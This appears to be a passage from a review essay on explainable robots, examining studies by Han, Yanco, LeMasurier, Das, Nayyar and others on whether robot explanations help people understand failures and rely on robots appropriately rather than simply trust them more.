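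Projection was the best single channel for explaining the detour, and 60% of participants worked out the reason from projection alone. The projected marks showed the obstacle and the path around it in one view, at their actual locations on the floor. For the compartment, speech alone was enough for many people to answer quickly.

Participants had more trouble working out what had happened with the picked object. With speech or projection alone, more people answered quickly, but more people also said they couldn't tell. According to Ngo and colleagues, only half of the participants who saw just the projection inferred correctly what had happened. Physical replay took longer but made the answers more accurate, likely in part because it is hard to tell where "from here" refers to unless the gripper is hovering over the spot.

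The results for speech depend heavily on what the robot said. For the compartment, the robot's sentence contained the answer, so participants only had to understand it. Such an explanation also requires the robot to describe correctly where it put the part, and a robot that had confused two compartments might well name the wrong one. Physical replay and projection partly avoid this problem because they can show the recorded position without naming it.

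Han and Yanco tested only three events, each with one set of sentences and images, so the channel that best explained a detour may not be best for every question about navigation. The participants also knew what they had to work out, whereas a factory worker would first have to suspect a mistake and choose which part of the robot's day to replay.

### Trust and workload

Participants also rated how much they trusted the robot and how demanding they found the task, but the published accounts of these ratings differ. Han and colleagues write in their 2022 paper on the replay system that there were "no conclusive findings" on either. Han and Yanco state in the abstract of their 2023 article that combining replay, speech and projection had the best outcome on both.

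The two statements can both be true if the combination had the best average scores but the differences from the other conditions were too small or too inconsistent to be convincing. The analysis might also have changed, since the article was still under review when the 2022 paper appeared. Either way, the evidence that replay helps people work out what a robot did is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them trust the robot more.

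## Does explaining lead people to rely on a robot appropriately?

An explanation could lead to appropriate reliance in three steps:

1. The explanation helps a person understand why the robot acted as it did, or why it failed.
2. That understanding helps the person predict when the robot will fail.
3. The prediction lets the person leave some tasks to the robot and take over the others.

For example, a worker who hears that Fetch's arm can't reach a caddy could work out that the robot will fail with any caddy that far back, and pull those caddies forward before it starts. But an explanation doesn't always help people predict failures. A worker who knows that one block slipped out of the gripper still can't tell when the next one will slip. And a busy worker may leave a task to the robot even when expecting it to fail.

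Han and Yanco collected evidence only on understanding. In the replay experiment, they measured whether people could work out what the robot had done. Han and Norton claimed in 2019 that people predict a robot's behavior better when they know its reasons. But participants in the cup and replay experiments were never asked whether the robot would succeed at its next task, and never had to choose between leaving a task to the robot and doing it themselves.

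The group mostly writes about gaining trust. LeMasurier and colleagues, who include Han and Yanco, recommend one kind of explanation because it raised trust and should therefore increase the adoption of robots. Yanco's earlier project with Aaron Steinfeld's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University aimed instead to foster "an appropriate level of trust based on the capabilities of the systems", according to the project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants.

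### More reliance and better reliance

An invented example shows why the two goals differ. Suppose a robot would do 80 of 100 tasks correctly and get 20 wrong. A user chooses correctly by relying on the robot for a task it will do correctly, or by not relying on it for a task it will get wrong.

| | Relies on the robot when it is right (of 80) | Relies on the robot when it is wrong (of 20) | Total reliance | Correct choices |
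|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Explanation A | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Explanation B | 78 | 4 | 82 | 94 |

With explanation A, the user hands the robot 16 more tasks than with no explanation but makes no more correct choices, because they reject less of its good work but accept more of its mistakes. The user does 16 fewer tasks by hand but accepts 8 more mistakes, so they are worse off than with no explanation if a mistake is more than twice as bad as doing a task by hand. Explanation B adds 14 correct choices but hardly changes total reliance, so a researcher who measured only reliance would pick A.

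A user who handed over all 100 tasks without thinking would also make 80 correct choices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* similarly argues that people can do well with an accurate AI system by accepting all its advice, but that this is compliance rather than judgment.

An explanation that only raises trust is likely to work like explanation A. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that, in experiments with AI assistants, higher trust went with more acceptance of wrong advice (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less rejection of correct advice (-0.74 to -0.90). Because these are correlations from software assistants, they can't show what would happen if a robot's explanation raised trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that the relationship between trust and reliance isn't linear.

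### Finding the cause of a failure

The group's best evidence on understanding comes from LeMasurier's experiment, in which 186 people watched videos of a Fetch robot failing to put a screw in a caddy. It failed because the screw bin was empty, somebody moved the bin while the robot was using it, or the caddy was out of reach. Each participant saw all three failures, each with a different kind of explanation.

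In one version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive version, it named the subgoal and action that had failed, much like the explanations in Han and colleagues' 2021 method. For the proactive version, the researchers added assumption checkers to the behavior tree. These nodes monitor whether the conditions for an action hold, such as whether the camera image is up to date. When a condition did not hold, the robot said that it would not be able to reach its subgoal and explained why, before trying an action that would probably fail.

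Participants then picked the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many picked the correct one.

| Failure | No explanation | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Trust followed the same order, averaging 3.66, 4.08 and 4.47 on a seven-point scale. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 participants chose the proactive one and 49 the reactive one.

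The paper gives too little attention to its result for the empty bin. The reactive robot said, in effect, that it could not pick a screw because it could not detect one. This was true, but 52% of the participants who heard it wrongly concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see. Only 5% of those who heard no explanation made that mistake. A worker who made it might check the camera when the robot only needed more screws. Across the three failures, participants were also more confident in their answers after a reactive explanation than after none. An explanation can therefore make people more confident while leading many of them to the wrong cause.

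The proactive explanations came earlier and contained more information, so the experiment can't show how much the timing mattered. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) provides evidence that the content matters by itself, since all its explanations came after the failure. Participants watched a simulated Fetch robot that was supposed to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. After six failures without explanations, they saw twelve more, and for each one they had to identify the cause and choose a fix.

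One group got no explanations for these twelve failures. A second heard only which action had failed, such as that the robot could not find the object. A third also heard the context, "because the object is hidden from view." Two more groups also heard the last action that had succeeded. The analysis covered 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group.

Explanations with context helped people identify causes more than explanations that named only the failed action, such as "look at chuck failed". They also helped people choose a fix, compared with no explanation. The version with both context and history did best overall. However, the explanations with context stated the cause outright, which made the test easier.

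In a second study with 41 people, explanations written by a neural network helped about as much as those the researchers wrote by hand, though the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. In testing, the network's explanations matched the correct one in 82% of cases on average. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects, and a person who believed that explanation would move the wrong thing. Das and colleagues did not separately report how people did when an explanation was wrong.

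Both research teams asked people to diagnose a robot that had failed or was about to, but not to predict which tasks it would do correctly. Their studies therefore support the claim that explanations help people understand a robot, but leave open whether that understanding leads people to rely on it appropriately.

### Leaving the robot alone

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) came closer to measuring reliance. Its 60 participants played the video game Snake while supervising Cozmo, a small robot that drove across a large map divided into squares. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet. Half the participants also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

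Participants couldn't pause the game, so they would play worse the more they watched the robot. Their performance therefore indirectly measured how willing they were to leave the robot alone. Each participant saw three runs, one without an error and two in which the robot entered a forbidden square.

The explanation had no overall effect on the game. On the first two maps, participants who had heard it pressed more keys and lost less often, but the difference disappeared on the third map. The early benefit is uncertain because the differences on individual maps were not statistically significant. The explanation also had no clear effect on trust ratings or how quickly people reported errors.

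If the early benefit is real, it is a small example of appropriate reliance, because people gave more attention to their own task without missing the robot's errors. But the errors were easy to catch, and nearly everyone reported them quickly. The same explanation might do harm in a harder supervision task. It told people what the robot was supposed to do, but the robot did something else in two of the three runs. Rosenthal and Carter suggest that such an explanation could lead people to assume the robot won't make mistakes.

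### Explanations that persuade

The main objection to the argument is that an explanation may make people rely on a robot more without helping them judge it better. In a simulated evacuation described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot first led people to a meeting room by an obviously bad route that included a figure eight around cubicles. When an emergency then began, the robot pointed toward one exit while a crowd of animated characters ran toward another.

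The experiment divided 240 participants equally among four messages. When the robot only asked whether they would like to follow it, 22% did. The share was 25% when the robot added "because I am a robot", 32% with "because I am an emergency robot", and 44% with "because I know the closest exit". In an earlier experiment, in which the robot gave no message, 12% followed it.

Nayyar and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations led more people to follow the robot, even when the explanations were uninformative. Their data support this only weakly. The share of people who followed was only three percentage points higher when the robot added the uninformative reason "Because I am a robot" than when it gave the same invitation without a reason. Neither message differed significantly from no message, as Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion.

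The reason that worked best is more worrying, because the robot's exit and the crowd's were equally far away. Participants could not check this, and the robot had just shown that it was bad at finding its way. Yet twice as many people followed it as when it gave no reason, a significant difference. A robot may therefore persuade people by giving a relevant reason, whether or not the reason is any good.

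But the experiment doesn't show that the explanations led people to make worse choices, because the two exits were equally distant and following the robot was neither right nor wrong. Testing for misplaced reliance would have required some trials in which the robot led people away from the better exit.

A more detailed explanation may not help. In a second experiment, the robot explained at length how it had learned the exits and would use its camera. This persuaded no more people than the short explanation did, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, cites earlier research that linked more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

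### Explaining limits

A robot can also explain its failures and limits. "I know the closest exit" gives a person a reason to follow the robot, but "I have lost track of my position" gives them a reason not to, which could reduce reliance when the robot is likely to be wrong.

The best support for this reply comes from Yanco's own earlier research, although the robot in that study gave no reasons. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied people operating a robot whose reliability rose and fell during a run. Operators could change how much control they gave the robot, and their pay depended on avoiding collisions, wrong turns and delays while doing secondary tasks. Twelve people worked without feedback, and another 16 saw one of two indicators of the robot's confidence.

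With the feedback, operators relied on the robot more appropriately. According to Yanco's slides for the talk *Designing Robots for Humans*, they divided control between themselves and the robot better, although their trust in it didn't change. The feedback also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often, so Yanco recommends giving it only when the robot is failing. That requires a robot that can detect its own failures, which the tree-based explanations can't guarantee.

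The result comes from small groups that also differed in age. The average age was 37 in the group without feedback and 22 in the group with it, and younger operators might have handled the controls differently regardless of feedback.

Desai and colleagues also asked participants repeatedly during each run how much they trusted the robot. They found that an early drop in reliability damaged trust in a way that a questionnaire at the end did not detect. A single rating after an experiment can therefore miss changes in trust while people are deciding how much to rely on the robot.

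Warnings about failures don't always make people take over. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) analyzed an experiment in which operators drove a robot through a slalom course and heard a warning after each wrong turn. Among operators who changed modes after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up trusted the robot less (a correlation of -0.40) but spent more time letting it drive itself (0.42). The researchers suspect, without being sure, that people facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's errors from their own and settle for the easier way to control it. Only about a tenth of all mode changes followed a warning, but the finding still undermines the assumption that people who expect a robot to fail will stop relying on it.

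Research on AI decision support also suggests that information about a system's reliability can help people more than reasons for its suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing how certain the system was significantly improved people's ability to accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, but written explanations did not.

A robot could give both kinds of information. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) uses assumption checkers to estimate a robot's chance of success while it works. In one example, a simulated robot arranging blocks reports that its chance is about 5%, and that it would have been 75% if the blocks had been in a position it could grip. A person could use this to decide whether to step in and what to change. In the 19 test trials, the estimates were off by about nine percentage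 points on average. Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and left a user study for later.

Other recent research on robots has focused on trust. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares four kinds of feedback from a robot that shares control with its user. Only simple visual feedback raised trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 in a sorting task, but it had no significant effect in a shelving task.

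Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) found that when a robot behaved unexpectedly, trust fell if the robot was less transparent but stayed stable if it was more transparent. Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, report that transparent communication partly restored trust after failures by cobots, robots built to work alongside people. Whether these effects are desirable depends on whether the robot is working properly. An explanation that keeps trust steady prevents needless worry if the robot left its usual route to avoid a spill, but if its navigation is failing, such an explanation could lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't.
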